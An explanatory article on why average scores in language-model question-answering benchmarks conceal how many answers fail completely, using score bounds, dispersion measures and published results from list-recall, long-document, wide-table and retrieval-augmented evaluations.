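# Why average scores hide failed answers in the evaluation of language-model question answering

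## What does an average score say about a set of answers?

A question-answering test measures how well a system answers a fixed list of questions, each with a reference answer. Most systems tested today run on a language model, a program that produces text after training on very large amounts of it. A grader marks each reply by comparing it with the reference answer, and the published result is usually the average of those marks. An average of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 can come from replies that are all fairly good or from a mixture of perfect and worthless ones, and the average alone does not show which.

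Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built *SQuAD*, a well-known early test of this kind. Crowdworkers read paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and wrote more than 100,000 questions whose answers are stretches of the text. For a paragraph on weather, the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" has the answer "gravity". The system receives the paragraph with the question and only has to find the right words in it. Other tests supply no text. In *ListQA*, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) put 9,045 questions to 34 language models, which had to answer each one from memory with a list of three to ten facts.

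Many working systems search for relevant text before they answer a question. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named this design retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. First a retriever, the search component, picks out the few passages in a document collection that best fit the question. Then a generator, which is the language model, receives the question and those passages and writes the answer. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of about 100 words; a company might use its own emails or manuals instead. The score of the final answer reflects both steps together. Because either step can go wrong, *AuditKIT* (2026), which describes a toolkit for evaluating language models, measures them separately.

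### How one answer gets its mark

A question score is the mark given to one answer. The simplest scoring rule, exact match, gives 1 if the answer has the same wording as an acceptable reference answer and 0 if it does not. Rajpurkar and colleagues ignored punctuation and articles, and the rule has barely changed in ten years; *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) uses nearly the same one. Exact match is harsh because it gives 0 even when two answers differ only in inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". Differences of this kind caused most of the mismatches when Rajpurkar and colleagues scored people against one another.

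F1 gives partial credit. It is the harmonic mean of precision (P), the fraction of the reply that is right, and recall (R), the fraction of the reference answer that the reply contains:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough", which has four words without "the", the reply "monsoon trough" has precision 1, since both its words are in the reference, and recall 0.5, since it contains two of the four. Its F1 is therefore 0.67. A reply that shares no word with the reference gets 0. The human answers in SQuAD scored 77.0 per cent on exact match and 86.8 per cent on average F1, a difference of 9.8 points due only to the marking rule.

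Word-for-word comparison suits short answers. *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (2026) drops exact match for long answers as too strict. Some graders count items or facts instead of words. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran pair each item in the model's list with its closest match in the reference list, and an LLM judge (a language model that grades answers) accepts or rejects each pair. The answer to one of their questions is three Bruno Mars songs. A list with two of those songs and two wrong ones would have precision 2/4, recall 2/3 and an F1 of 0.57. *MM-BizRAG* (2026) does much the same for free prose. A judge breaks the reply and the reference into single facts and checks each list against the other.

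A judge can also give one overall mark under a rubric, a written description of what each mark means. Verma, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *SynthDocBench*, had a judge mark answers about long documents from 0 to 10. A 10 means that all key facts are present and correct, a 6 or 7 that the core is right but some detail is missing, and a 0 or 1 that the answer is wrong, invented or in conflict with the reference. *Are We on the Right Way for Assessing Document Retrieval-Augmented Generation?* (2025) uses a scale from 1 to 10, and Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *WINSYN*, use one from 1 to 5 for overall quality. Subtracting the lowest possible mark and dividing by the difference between the highest and lowest possible marks converts such marks to a scale from 0 to 1. A 3 on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes 0.5 rather than 0.6, because the worst possible answer gets a 1, not a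 0.

### Two systems with an average of 0.8

Suppose two systems answer the same 100 questions. System X scores 0.8 on every question, while System Y scores 1 on 80 questions and 0 on the other 20. Both systems have an average score of 0.8.

Every answer from X is mostly right but has some error or omission, so none is worthless. If the grader counts facts, an answer might contain four of the five facts the user needed, plus one wrong statement. Users can learn to expect this, but they have to check or complete every answer. Y's answers are complete and correct four times out of five. The rest are worthless, though they may read as fluently as the good ones. If the failures fall at random, someone who asks Y five questions a day will get at least one worthless answer on about two days in three ($1 - 0.8^5 = 0.67$).

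Counting such differences requires a threshold. An answer is near-zero, or collapsed, if its score is at or below a stated threshold close to the lowest value of the scale. A threshold of exactly zero would miss some wrong answers, because a wrong answer can score a few hundredths under F1 by sharing a word such as "of" with the reference answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, a threshold of 0.1 is reasonable. On the rubric of Verma and colleagues, it covers marks 0 and 1, which are for wrong and invented answers. The near-zero share is the fraction of questions that receive a near-zero answer, and the perfect-score rate is the fraction whose answer receives the highest possible score. Both are 0 for X, while Y has a near-zero share of 20 per cent and a perfect-score rate of 80 per cent.

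Y's scores are bimodal, meaning they cluster around two separate values, here the bottom and the top of the scale. Verma and colleagues interpret two such peaks in a judge's marks as a sign that the model either fully recovers an answer or fully misses it, and a single peak at 6 or 7 as a sign of consistent but imprecise retrieval. Scores are zero-inflated when a large group sits at exactly zero and the rest spread over the scale. For example, one small model in Tuck and Verma's *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) produced no valid word on 51 per cent of the word puzzles.

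### What the average leaves open

X and Y are two cases out of very many, and a short calculation gives the limits. Take scores between 0 and 1 with average $m$, a threshold $t$ below 1, and a near-zero share $p$. A near-zero answer scores at most $t$, and any other answer scores at most 1. The average therefore cannot be higher than it would be with every answer at its own ceiling:

$$m \le p \cdot t + (1-p) \cdot 1 = 1 - p(1-t)$$

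Solving for $p$ gives

$$p \le \frac{1-m}{1-t}$$

Scores reach this limit when every near-zero answer gets exactly $t$ and every other answer gets 1. If $m$ is above $t$, $p$ can also be 0, because every answer can score exactly $m$, as in system X.

With $m = 0.8$ and $t = 0.1$, the near-zero share can be anything from 0 to 0.2/0.9, or about 22 per cent. This maximum is slightly higher than Y's 20 per cent because each near-zero answer can still score up to 0.1. For example, on 100 questions, 22 answers at 0.1 and 78 at just under 1 also total 80 points.

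The perfect-score rate, $q$, can vary even more, from 0 to $m$ when $m$ is below 1. It cannot exceed $m$ because perfect answers alone contribute $q$ to the average, and the other answers cannot contribute a negative amount. Y is at this upper limit, while X is at the lower limit, with no perfect answers. A set can also contain failures without containing any perfect answers. For example, 10 answers at 0 and 90 at eight ninths average 0.8.

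| Average score | Possible near-zero share (threshold 0.1) | Possible perfect-score rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 to 56% | 0 to 50% |
| 0.70 | 0 to 33% | 0 to 70% |
| 0.80 | 0 to 22% | 0 to 80% |
| 0.90 | 0 to 11% | 0 to 90% |
| 0.95 | 0 to 6% | 0 to 95% |

A very high average limits how many answers can fail. At an average of 0.95, no more than about one answer in eighteen can score near zero. Averages on hard tests are much lower. In ListQA, the best model without extended reasoning had an average F1 below 0.37, and at an average of 0.37, anywhere from 0 to 70 per cent of answers could score near zero.

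*AuditKIT* contains an example of the extreme case. A small model answered six questions from passages that a simple keyword search had found. Its average F1 was 0.333, and the fraction of its answers that matched the reference almost word for word was also 0.333. Two perfect answers account for the whole average, so the other four scored zero. From the average F1 alone, a reader might just as easily have assumed that each of the six answers was a third right. Six questions are far too few to judge the system by.

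### Why the standard deviation does not settle it

Researchers often print a standard deviation beside the average. It is the square root of the variance, and the variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. For scores between 0 and 1 the variance has a ceiling, which follows from writing it as the average of the squared scores minus $m^2$. A number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its own square, so the average of the squares is at most $m$, and

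$$\text{variance} \le m - m^2 = m(1-m)$$

The two sides are equal only if every score is 0 or 1, because those are the only numbers that equal their own squares. At an average of 0.8, the largest possible variance is 0.16, which is a standard deviation of 0.4. Y reaches this maximum, while X has a standard deviation of 0.

The standard deviation shows the shape of the distribution in these two extreme cases, but not in the cases between them. Suppose two more systems each answer 100 questions. The first scores 1 on 50 questions and 0.6 on the other 50. The second scores 0 on 5 questions, 0.8 on 75 and 1 on 20. Both have an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2, but the first never scores below 0.6, while the second gives a worthless answer to one question in twenty. The first also gives more than twice as many perfect answers.

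Reporting the standard deviation alongside the average still helps. Cantelli's inequality uses the mean and variance to limit the share of values that can lie far below the mean. For an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2, at most 7.5 per cent of scores can be near zero, compared with 22 per cent when only the average is known. This limit doesn't show whether the true share is 0 or about one in thirteen, a difference that would matter to a user.

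Reporting the median, the middle score, alongside the average may not help much when most marks are perfect. *XHotpotQA* (2026) gives a judge's marks for 460 answers from each of two versions of its dataset. The averages are 95.5 and 94.2, the standard deviations are 14.5 and 19.5, and both medians are 100. Between 6 and 7 per cent of the marks are below 80. Some of those must be far below 80, since marks in the seventies could not produce standard deviations this large, but we can't tell from these figures how many are near zero. In the second version, 31 answers scored below 80, and the figures are equally consistent with all 31 scoring in the low twenties or about half of them scoring exactly zero.

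### Right-or-wrong marks and composite marks

The problem does not arise when an answer can only be right or wrong. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a judge gives 1 to an answer that agrees with the reference and 0 to any other, so the average is accuracy, the fraction of answers that are right. Accuracy equals the perfect-score rate, and subtracting it from 1 gives the near-zero share, so the average fully describes the distribution of scores.

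A pass mark turns graded scores into pass-or-fail scores. Verma and colleagues set one at 6 out of 10 and report the pass rate beside the average mark. The two measures can rank question types differently. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had a lower average on chart questions than on complex multi-step ones (4.44 against 4.66) but passed more of them (45.7 against 36.0 per cent). Presumably its marks on chart questions were more spread out, with more good answers and more bad ones. The pass rate cannot confirm that, since a 5 and a 0 both count as a fail.

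Composite scores, which average several measures of the same answer, make collapse harder to see. Sutradhar and colleagues tested RAG agents on simulated company email and scored each answer from 0 to 1 on five measures. They gave completeness and soundness (factual accuracy) a weight of 0.30 each, relevance and faithfulness to the retrieved emails 0.15 each, and readability 0.10. An answer with none of the required information but full marks on everything else would get 0.70, so a near-zero threshold would miss it.

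Their results include a milder case. In one run, with misleading and irrelevant emails mixed into the collection, an agent averaged 0.589 on the composite but only 0.147 on completeness. The completeness figure is also an average over questions, so the limits derived above apply to it too. Completeness could have been near zero on none of the questions or on almost 95 per cent of them.

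## How often do answer scores gather at zero and at full marks?

Only the scores of individual answers can show where a system lies within these limits. A few research groups have published these scores, or enough about them to estimate their distribution roughly. The distribution varies with the task, the model and the number of parts in a full answer.

### Lists recalled from memory

ListQA has the largest pile of zeros on record here. When Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran pair the items of the two lists, they choose the pairing with the most words in common, and any item in the reply without a partner counts as wrong. If the reference has $a$ items, the reply has $b$ and the judge accepts $c$ pairs, F1 simplifies to

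$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{a+b}$$

One question asks for the four Academy Awards that the film *All Quiet on the Western Front* won. One model named all four and invented a fifth, scoring 8/9, or 0.89. Another named all four and invented three more, scoring 0.73. A third gave a neatly formatted list of three wrong awards and scored 0.

The formula leaves a gap just above zero. Reference lists have at most ten items, so a reply of up to ten items with one right item scores at least 2/20, or 0.1. Answers that score near zero on this test therefore nearly always contain no right items.

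Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran tested the 34 models in 42 configurations, because some models ran both with and without extended reasoning. Most configurations had zero-inflated scores. In one of these, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning, they report that 39.2 per cent of the answer lists had nothing right and scored 0. The average across all its lists was 0.346, so the other 60.8 per cent must have averaged 0.346/0.608, or 0.57, and the overall average describes neither group well.

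The high share of zero scores does not depend on which model judged the answers. When three smaller models marked the same 9,045 answers again, the share of zeros ranged from 37.8 to 39.7 per cent across all four judges. Weaker answering models must score zero even more often. Ministral 3 3B, a small open model, averaged 0.033. If its lists had no more than ten items, every answer above zero scored at least 0.1, so at least two-thirds of its answers must have scored zero.

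The strongest models that reasoned before answering, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, had bimodal scores instead. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran judged this from plots of the scores, without a formal test. A better model can therefore have more divided scores than a weak one, whose scores have a single peak at zero. As models improve, many answers move to the top of the scale, but a group of complete failures remains at zero.

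Some of the split in scores comes from differences in difficulty between questions. ListQA mixes simple questions, which ask for a list of names, with complex ones, which also ask for details about each name (such as who received an award and whether they won). Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.430 on the simple questions and 0.224 on the complex ones. Combining an easy set with a hard one can produce two peaks in the scores even if each set has only one.

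In another experiment, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran gave nine of the models the Wikipedia page that the annotator had taken the answer from. This imitates a RAG system whose search step always finds the right page.

| Model | Average F1 from memory | Average F1 with the source page | Highest possible share of zeros with the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.346 | 0.847 | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.280 | 0.830 | 17% |
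| Gemma 4 31B | 0.160 | 0.805 | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.270 | 0.758 | 24% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.048 | 0.477 | 52% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.033 | 0.376 | 62% |

The last column applies the limit from the previous section, which is $1-m$ for scores of exactly zero. Giving Claude Opus 4.6 the right page cut its share of zeros from 39 per cent to at most 15. It also nearly closed the gap between simple and complex questions, with scores of 0.860 and 0.828. The averages for the two smallest models are low enough that half the questions or more could still have scored zero, even with the right page.

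### Long documents marked from 0 to 10

SynthDocBench has 1,788 questions about 200 machine-written reports, which average 51 pages and are full of charts. The models see the pages only as images. Verma and colleagues plotted the judge's marks for each of the eight models they tested. They interpreted two peaks as a sign that a model's answers were all-or-nothing, and one peak at 6 or 7 as a sign that it answered consistently but imprecisely.

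The paper describes only two of the eight plots in its text, and neither has two peaks. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the only model whose marks pile up strongly at the high end, and those of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, lie near 0. The published averages and pass rates fit these descriptions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an average mark of 1.08 and passed 8.1 per cent of the questions with a 6 or better, so at least six in ten of its answers must have got a 0 or a 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 7.19 and passed 72.5 per cent. Even if all its failed answers got a 5, the highest failing mark, its passing answers would still have averaged 8.0, so they did not cluster at 6 or 7.

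For the models in the middle, the average score and pass rate do not show how bad the failed answers were. GPT-4o averaged 4.38 and passed 38.6 per cent, so its failed answers could have averaged anything from 0.8 (mostly worthless) to 3.4 (many half right).

The results for single difficulty levels are more informative. At the easiest level, the model reads a value off a chart or a table, and the hardest level requires much more interpretation.

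| Model | Easiest level: pass rate | Easiest level: average mark | Hardest level: pass rate | Hardest level: average mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.4% | 7.84 | 67.0% | 6.48 |
| Qwen3.5-VL-122B | 70.7% | 7.16 | 52.8% | 6.02 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 64.8% | 6.48 | 45.7% | 5.36 |
| InternVL3-78B | 43.7% | 4.42 | 19.8% | 3.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.2% | 3.81 | 15.4% | 3.18 |
| GPT-4o | 27.1% | 2.68 | 17.3% | 3.54 |
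| GPT-5.4 | 23.1% | 2.37 | 25.9% | 4.02 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.5% | 0.17 | 0.5% | 0.26 |

On the easiest level, the average mark for each of the eight models is within about a tenth of a mark of ten times its pass rate. This is what would happen if the judge gave only 0s and 10s, and it is hard to see what else would produce the same pattern at pass rates from 1.5 to 78.4 per cent. The judge could give any of eleven marks but apparently used little besides 0 and 10. This makes sense because a reading of a single bar is either right or wrong.

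This relation does not hold on the hardest level. GPT-4o passed 17.3 per cent of those questions, which could contribute at most 1.73 to its average of 3.54. Its failed answers must therefore have averaged at least 2.2, so many of them earned partial credit. With the same judge and rubric, GPT-4o's scores were nearly all-or-nothing on one kind of question and spread out on another.

### Large tables: much partial credit, few perfect answers

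Answers with hundreds of parts can be mostly right but almost never perfect. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has 200 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, in which a system searches the live web and fills in a table. One task is to list every Taylor Swift concert from January 2010 to May 2025, with the date, tour, country, city and venue. The correct table has 533 rows.

Wong and colleagues score each table in three ways. Cell-level F1 compares single cells with the reference table. Row-level F1 gives credit for a row only if every cell in it is right. The success rate is the share of tables that get full marks by matching the reference completely. They ran every system four times on each task and averaged the results. The best success rate was 5.1 per cent, for a team of agents running on OpenAI's o3. The same runs had a row-level F1 of 0.38 and a cell-level F1 of 0.57.

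People did better, but by less than one might expect. Ten people each worked alone on two of the tasks, with any tools they liked and no time limit. Their 20 tables scored 82 per cent on cell-level F1, and 4 were perfect.

Later systems have raised all three figures. In *Web2BigTable*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one model splits the task and up to ten others search in parallel and share notes. It got 38.5 per cent of the tables exactly right. In *WIDESEEK-R1*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, to direct copies of itself.

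| System on WideSearch | Cell-level F1 | Row-level F1 | Exact tables | Cell-level F1 of the inexact tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideSeek-R1-4B | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.4% | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1, one agent | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.4% | 0.41 |
| OpenAI o3, several agents | 0.57 | 0.38 | 5.1% | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, several agents | 0.62 | 0.39 | 3.6% | 0.61 |
| Web2BigTable | 0.80 | 0.64 | 38.5% | 0.68 |
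| One person alone (20 tasks) | 0.82 | 0.69 | 20% | 0.78 |

The last column is also calculated. An exact table has an F1 of 1, so o3's other tables averaged (0.573 − 0.051)/0.949, or 0.55. On average, inexact tables from these systems are about half to two thirds right, though some may have scored zero. A reply that is not a readable table with the right columns gets zero automatically.

Perfect tables are rare partly because the tables are so big, averaging 939 cells in the English tasks. If errors occurred independently across cells, a system with 99 per cent of its cells right would produce an exact table less than once in 10,000 attempts. With 99.9 per cent right, it would do so about 39 per cent of the time. Web2BigTable reached nearly that rate with a cell-level F1 of only 0.80, so its errors must be heavily concentrated in some tables.

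The 38.5 per cent success rate needs some caution because Huang and colleagues let the system build up written strategies on 20 practice tasks, which they made by changing details of the benchmark's own tasks, such as the time range. The test tasks were new to the system, but the practice tasks were similar to them. Without the learned strategies for splitting tasks, the success rate fell by more than four fifths, to 7.0 per cent, while average cell-level F1 fell only from 0.80 to 0.63.

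*SearchOS-V1* (July 2026) reports lower F1 scores for a new run of Web2BigTable, 0.74 for cells and 0.55 for rows. The paper's own system reached 0.80 and 0.57. Its cell-level F1 equals what Huang and colleagues reported for their system, but its row-level F1 is 0.07 lower. Row-level F1 can differ at the same cell-level average because wrong cells can be concentrated in a few rows or spread across many, which makes more rows wrong.

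The pattern also appears in smaller tables. Jeong (2026), in *Ko-WideSearch*, tested twenty systems on 228 Korean tables with an average of 19 rows and 64 cells to fill in. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got the most tables exactly right, 19.3 per cent, with a row-level F1 of 0.54 and a cell-level score of 0.74. It scored 0.93 for finding the right set of rows. Jeong calls this last measure "Item-F1", but Wong and colleagues use that name for their cell-level score.

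Jeong also sorted the tables by what first went wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 16 per cent completely. Another 66 per cent were partial successes, with essentially the right rows but at least one wrong cell. In the remaining 18 per cent, the set of rows was substantially wrong.

In the same test, the Korean model Solar-Open-2-preview got 9.7 per cent of the tables exactly right, against 5.7 per cent for GPT-5.4 mini, but its row-level F1 was lower, at 0.24 against 0.33. Solar did well on a few short tables and badly on the rest. On 37 per cent of the tasks it returned no readable table, often because it wrote its findings as prose or a numbered list.

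### A study in which few answers failed

Scores need not split between zero and full marks. Chong (2026), in *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization*, tested a RAG system on five long public documents, including the EU's data protection law and the United Nations staff rules. The system had four optional features: adding neighbouring passages, breaking the question into smaller searches, finding relevant sections through the table of contents, and checking the finished answer for missing parts and searching again. Switching each on or off gives $2^4 = 16$ configurations. Two language models each answered 24 questions in every configuration. Of the 768 planned answers, 759 received scores.

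Claude Opus 4.6, acting as judge, marked each answer from 1 to 5 separately for accuracy, completeness and usefulness, and Chong averaged the three marks. The overall average was 4.04, with a standard deviation of 0.83. Only 39 answers, or 5.1 per cent, scored below 2.5.

A cutoff of 2.5 on Chong's scale is also far higher than a near-zero threshold. It corresponds to 0.375 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a threshold of 0.1 would correspond to only 1.4 on Chong's scale. The true share of near-zero scores is therefore at most 5.1 per cent, and probably well below that. The average alone would have allowed a share of up to 27 per cent, and the average and standard deviation together up to 9 per cent.

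Three questions, each with several parts, account for 32 of the 39 low scores. Each question received at most 32 answers, so about a third of the answers to those three scored below 2.5, compared with about 1 per cent for the other 21 questions. The low scores occurred with both models and in configurations with and without the extra features, so Chong attributed them to the questions rather than to any feature. The overall rate of 5.1 per cent overstates the risk for someone who asks mostly simple questions and probably understates it for someone who needs exhaustive lists of rules and exceptions.

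Chong checked whether the judge had marked too generously. Two people marked 24 of the answers, one per question, without seeing the judge's marks or each other's. Two other language models marked nearly all the answers.

| Who marked the answers again | Answers | Average difference from the first judge | Correlation with the first judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 24 | −0.43 | 0.69 |
| Second person | 24 | −0.96 | 0.64 |
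| gpt-6-sol (OpenAI) | 758 | −0.85 | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 758 | −0.53 | 0.84 |
| First judge, reworded instructions | 758 | +0.05 | 0.95 |

All four new judges were stricter than the first. A constant difference would cancel out when configurations are compared, as Chong points out, but it would change the share of answers below a fixed score. Chong did not recount the low scores under the stricter judges. As a rough estimate, if gpt-6-sol's marks followed a bell curve with the same spread as the first judge's, about a fifth would be below 2.5, but only one or two in a hundred would be 1.4 or lower. So 5.1 per cent is too low an estimate of the share of poor answers, but the finding that worthless answers were rare would probably still hold.

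### How to tell two peaks from one

A natural first step is to plot a histogram of the scores. For marks from 1 to 5 or 0 to 10, each mark should have its own bar. For F1, scores of exactly 0 and exactly 1 need their own bars, because a first bar running from 0 to 0.2 would mix answers that got nothing right with answers that are partly right.

A cumulative curve avoids the choice by showing, for every score on the scale, the fraction of answers at or below that score. Its height at the threshold is the near-zero share, and its final jump at the top of the scale is the perfect-score rate. Two separate groups of scores appear as two steep stretches with a flat stretch between them. For system Y from the previous section, the curve jumps to 0.2 at a score of 0, then stays flat until it jumps to 1 at a score of 1.

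Statisticians also have formal tests. The best known is the dip test, which J. A. Hartigan and P. M. Hartigan published in 1985. The cumulative curve of a single-peaked distribution gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. The test searches among all such curves for the one closest to the data, and the dip is the largest vertical gap that remains:

$$D = \min_{G} \max_x |F(x) - G(x)|$$

Here $F$ is the cumulative curve of the scores and $G$ runs over all single-peaked curves. The dip cannot exceed 0.25. When only two scores occur, the dip is half the smaller group's share, so Y has a dip of 0.10. To judge whether a dip is too large to be due to chance, the test compares it with the dips of random samples of the same size from a flat distribution. With 100 answers, a dip above about 0.05 is significant at the 5 per cent level.

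The bimodality coefficient is quicker to compute. In its simplest form, for large samples, it is

$$BC = \frac{g^2 + 1}{k}$$

where $g$ is the skewness, a measure of how lopsided the scores are, and $k$ is the kurtosis, which grows with the weight of extreme scores. A flat distribution has a coefficient of 5/9, or about 0.56, and analysts commonly take anything higher as a hint of two peaks. Scores with only two values, such as Y's, reach the maximum of 1.

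Both methods give misleading results on coarse scales with lopsided marks, which a lenient judge produces. Suppose a judge marks 100 answers and gives 60 fives, 25 fours, 10 threes and 5 twos. The marks have one peak, at 5, but the dip is 0.125, larger than Y's, and the bimodality coefficient is 0.72, well above 0.56.

The dip test fails here because the cumulative curve of whole-number marks is a staircase. A single-peaked curve may jump only once, at its peak, so at each of the other steps it differs from the data's curve by at least half the height of the step. The 25 fours alone create a gap of at least 0.125. The coefficient fails because the tail of lower marks on one side makes $g$ large.

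An analyst can correct the dip test by comparing the dip with those of single-peaked samples rounded to the same marks, instead of samples from a flat distribution. Adding a random amount of up to half a step to each mark also works, because it smooths the stepped distribution. F1 needs similar care on short lists, where only a few fractions are possible and scores pile up at values such as 0.5 and 0.67.

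Even a sound dip test checks only whether scores have more than one peak, so it can miss worthless answers. If 5 answers in 100 are worthless and the rest form a single peak, the worthless ones add only about 0.025 to the dip, which is too little for the test to detect. The test can also class zero-inflated scores as single-peaked, with the peak at zero, if the other scores become less common towards full marks. For that reason, a model that fails completely on two in five ListQA questions could still have its scores classed as single-peaked.

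### How far these cases generalise

Researchers seldom publish the distribution of scores, so the known cases are a small, haphazard sample. They also differ widely. ListQA tests memory, mostly about American subjects. SynthDocBench uses artificial reports, WideSearch has very large tables, and Chong's results rest on 24 questions, however many times the system answered them. Averaging these studies would not show how often the scores of question-answering systems in general gather at zero and at full marks.

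The link between the shape of the score distribution and the kind of question is more likely to carry over. When the answer is one fact, scores tend to be either zero or full marks even on a graded scale, as on the easiest level of SynthDocBench. When the answer has many parts, partial credit is common, and perfect answers become rarer as the number of parts grows. These answers score zero only if all their parts fail together, as they do when the model has no information about the subject or the search step misses the only useful page.

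The share of failed answers is the result that generalizes least to other test conditions. On the same ListQA questions, with the same scoring rule, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on 39 per cent when it answered from memory and on at most 15 per cent when it had the source page.

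## Why do retrieval-augmented systems fail completely on some questions?

Claude Opus 4.6 failed less often with the source page because a model that has the right text seldom gets everything wrong. A RAG system has to find that text itself. When the answer is in a single document, the search step either returns the document or misses it, so the model writes some answers with the evidence and others without it. The average score combines the two groups:

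$$m = c \cdot q_f + (1-c) \cdot q_n$$

Here $c$ is the retrieval coverage, the fraction of questions for which the search step returns usable documents. The average score is $q_f$ on those questions (found) and $q_n$ on the rest (not found). System Y fits the formula with $c = 0.8$, $q_f = 1$ and $q_n = 0$. Only better search, not better writing, could improve Y, and it could remove all of Y's failures.

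*Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) applies the same reasoning to answers that are either right or wrong. The chance of a right answer through search is the chance that the search returns the right passages multiplied by the chance that the model answers correctly from them. *Practical RAG Evaluation* (2025) isolates the second factor by computing accuracy only on questions whose needed passages all appear in the top search results.

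### The Danish National Encyclopedia

In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) measured both parts of the mixture on the Danish National Encyclopedia, which has about 240,000 articles. They ran 1,000 real queries from its search logs, most of them short, such as *Menneskets anatomi* ("human anatomy"), through five search methods. A language model then wrote an answer from whatever each search returned.

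An LLM judge marked every answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the sources and for relevance to the question, and the question's score was the average of the two marks. If a search returned no documents, the system declined to answer, and Hussain and Nielbo gave that query the lowest score, 1.

| Method | How it searches | Coverage | Average over answered questions | Average over all questions |
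|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Finds the passages closest in meaning to the query | 62.6% | 4.287 | 3.058 |
| Semantic-CE | Does the same, then re-sorts the results with a second model | 62.8% | 4.321 | 3.086 |
| Hybrid | Combines closeness in meaning with keyword matching | 72.2% | 4.335 | 3.408 |
| QE-CE | Has a language model add related search terms first | 77.9% | 4.338 | 3.601 |
| HyDE | Has a language model write a hypothetical answer, then looks for passages similar to it | 86.4% | 4.407 | 3.944 |

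The mixture formula reproduces the last column. For Semantic and HyDE, it gives

$$0.626 \times 4.287 + 0.374 \times 1 = 3.058$$

$$0.864 \times 4.407 + 0.136 \times 1 = 3.944$$

When the five methods found documents, their answers were almost equally good, with average scores no more than 0.12 points apart. The share of unanswered queries varied much more, from 37.4 per cent with Semantic to 13.6 per cent with HyDE. A second judge model gave slightly lower scores, but HyDE still ranked first and Semantic last.

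Hussain and Nielbo also calculated that 83 per cent of the variance in scores for Semantic, and 69 per cent for HyDE, depends on whether the search returned anything. The remaining variance implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 among the answered queries for both methods, so some of those answers must have scored well below the average of 4.3 or 4.4.

### Where HyDE's lead comes from

HyDE's average is 0.886 points higher than Semantic's. To split this gain exactly, let $f$ be the score of an unanswered query, here 1, and rewrite the mixture as

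$$m = f + c\,(q_f - f)$$

Every query starts at $f$, and an answered one adds the distance between $f$ and the quality of its answer. Subtracting Semantic's average (S) from HyDE's (H) gives

$$m_H - m_S = (c_H - c_S)(q_S - f) + c_H\,(q_H - q_S)$$

where $q_S$ and $q_H$ are the averages over answered questions. With the numbers from the table, the contributions are

$$0.238 \times (4.287 - 1) = 0.782$$

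$$0.864 \times 0.120 = 0.104$$

Higher coverage therefore accounts for 0.782 points, or 88 per cent of the gain, and better answers account for 0.104.

Hussain and Nielbo split the gain differently. They multiplied the extra coverage by the full 4.287, which gives 1.020, and multiplied the improvement in answers by Semantic's coverage, which gives 0.076. These add up to more than the actual gain, leaving a residual of −0.209. They attribute the residual to harder queries, arguing that the queries only HyDE could answer got worse answers than Semantic's average.

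The residual follows from the formula instead. A newly answered query rises from 1 to 4.287, so it gains 3.287 points and not 4.287. Their formula leaves out that starting score of 1, which overstates the gain by $0.238 \times 1 = 0.238$. It also leaves out the cross term, $0.238 \times 0.120 = 0.029$, because the newly answered queries benefit from HyDE's better answers too. Together these make

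$$-0.238 + 0.029 = -0.209$$

A residual of about −0.2 would have appeared even if the extra queries had been no harder than the others.

Even so, the extra queries may well have been harder. All five methods answered 500 of the real queries. HyDE averaged 4.60 on these, so its other 364 answers must have averaged about 4.15. Semantic averaged 4.47 on the shared queries and, by the same calculation, 3.58 on its other 126. Queries that at least one method missed therefore tended to get worse answers even from the methods that found something. The averages over answered questions already include this difference in difficulty, so it cannot also explain the residual.

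### Searching again after a miss

Since most of the loss came from empty searches, Hussain and Nielbo built a cascade that starts with Hybrid, the method that needs the least computation, and moves to QE-CE and then HyDE only when a search returns no documents. The cascade averaged 4.084, compared with 3.944 for HyDE on every query. It also took 65.6 seconds per query instead of 96.2, because only 27.8 per cent of the queries needed a language model to help with the search.

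The cascade's higher score comes mostly from the 722 queries for which Hybrid found documents, since HyDE already rescues missed queries. Hybrid and HyDE scored the same on 59.6 per cent of those 722. Hybrid scored higher on 21.2 per cent, by an average of 2.01 points, and HyDE on 19.3 per cent, by an average of 1.32. Hybrid's net advantage totals 123.5 points, or 0.124 per query over all 1,000, which is most of the cascade's lead of 0.140. A shorter cascade that went straight from Hybrid to HyDE led by exactly 0.124.

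Hussain and Nielbo think HyDE's hypothetical answer pulls the search towards neighbouring articles when the query already names the right one. Some of the large losses may also come from queries on which HyDE found nothing, each of which would lose about three points.

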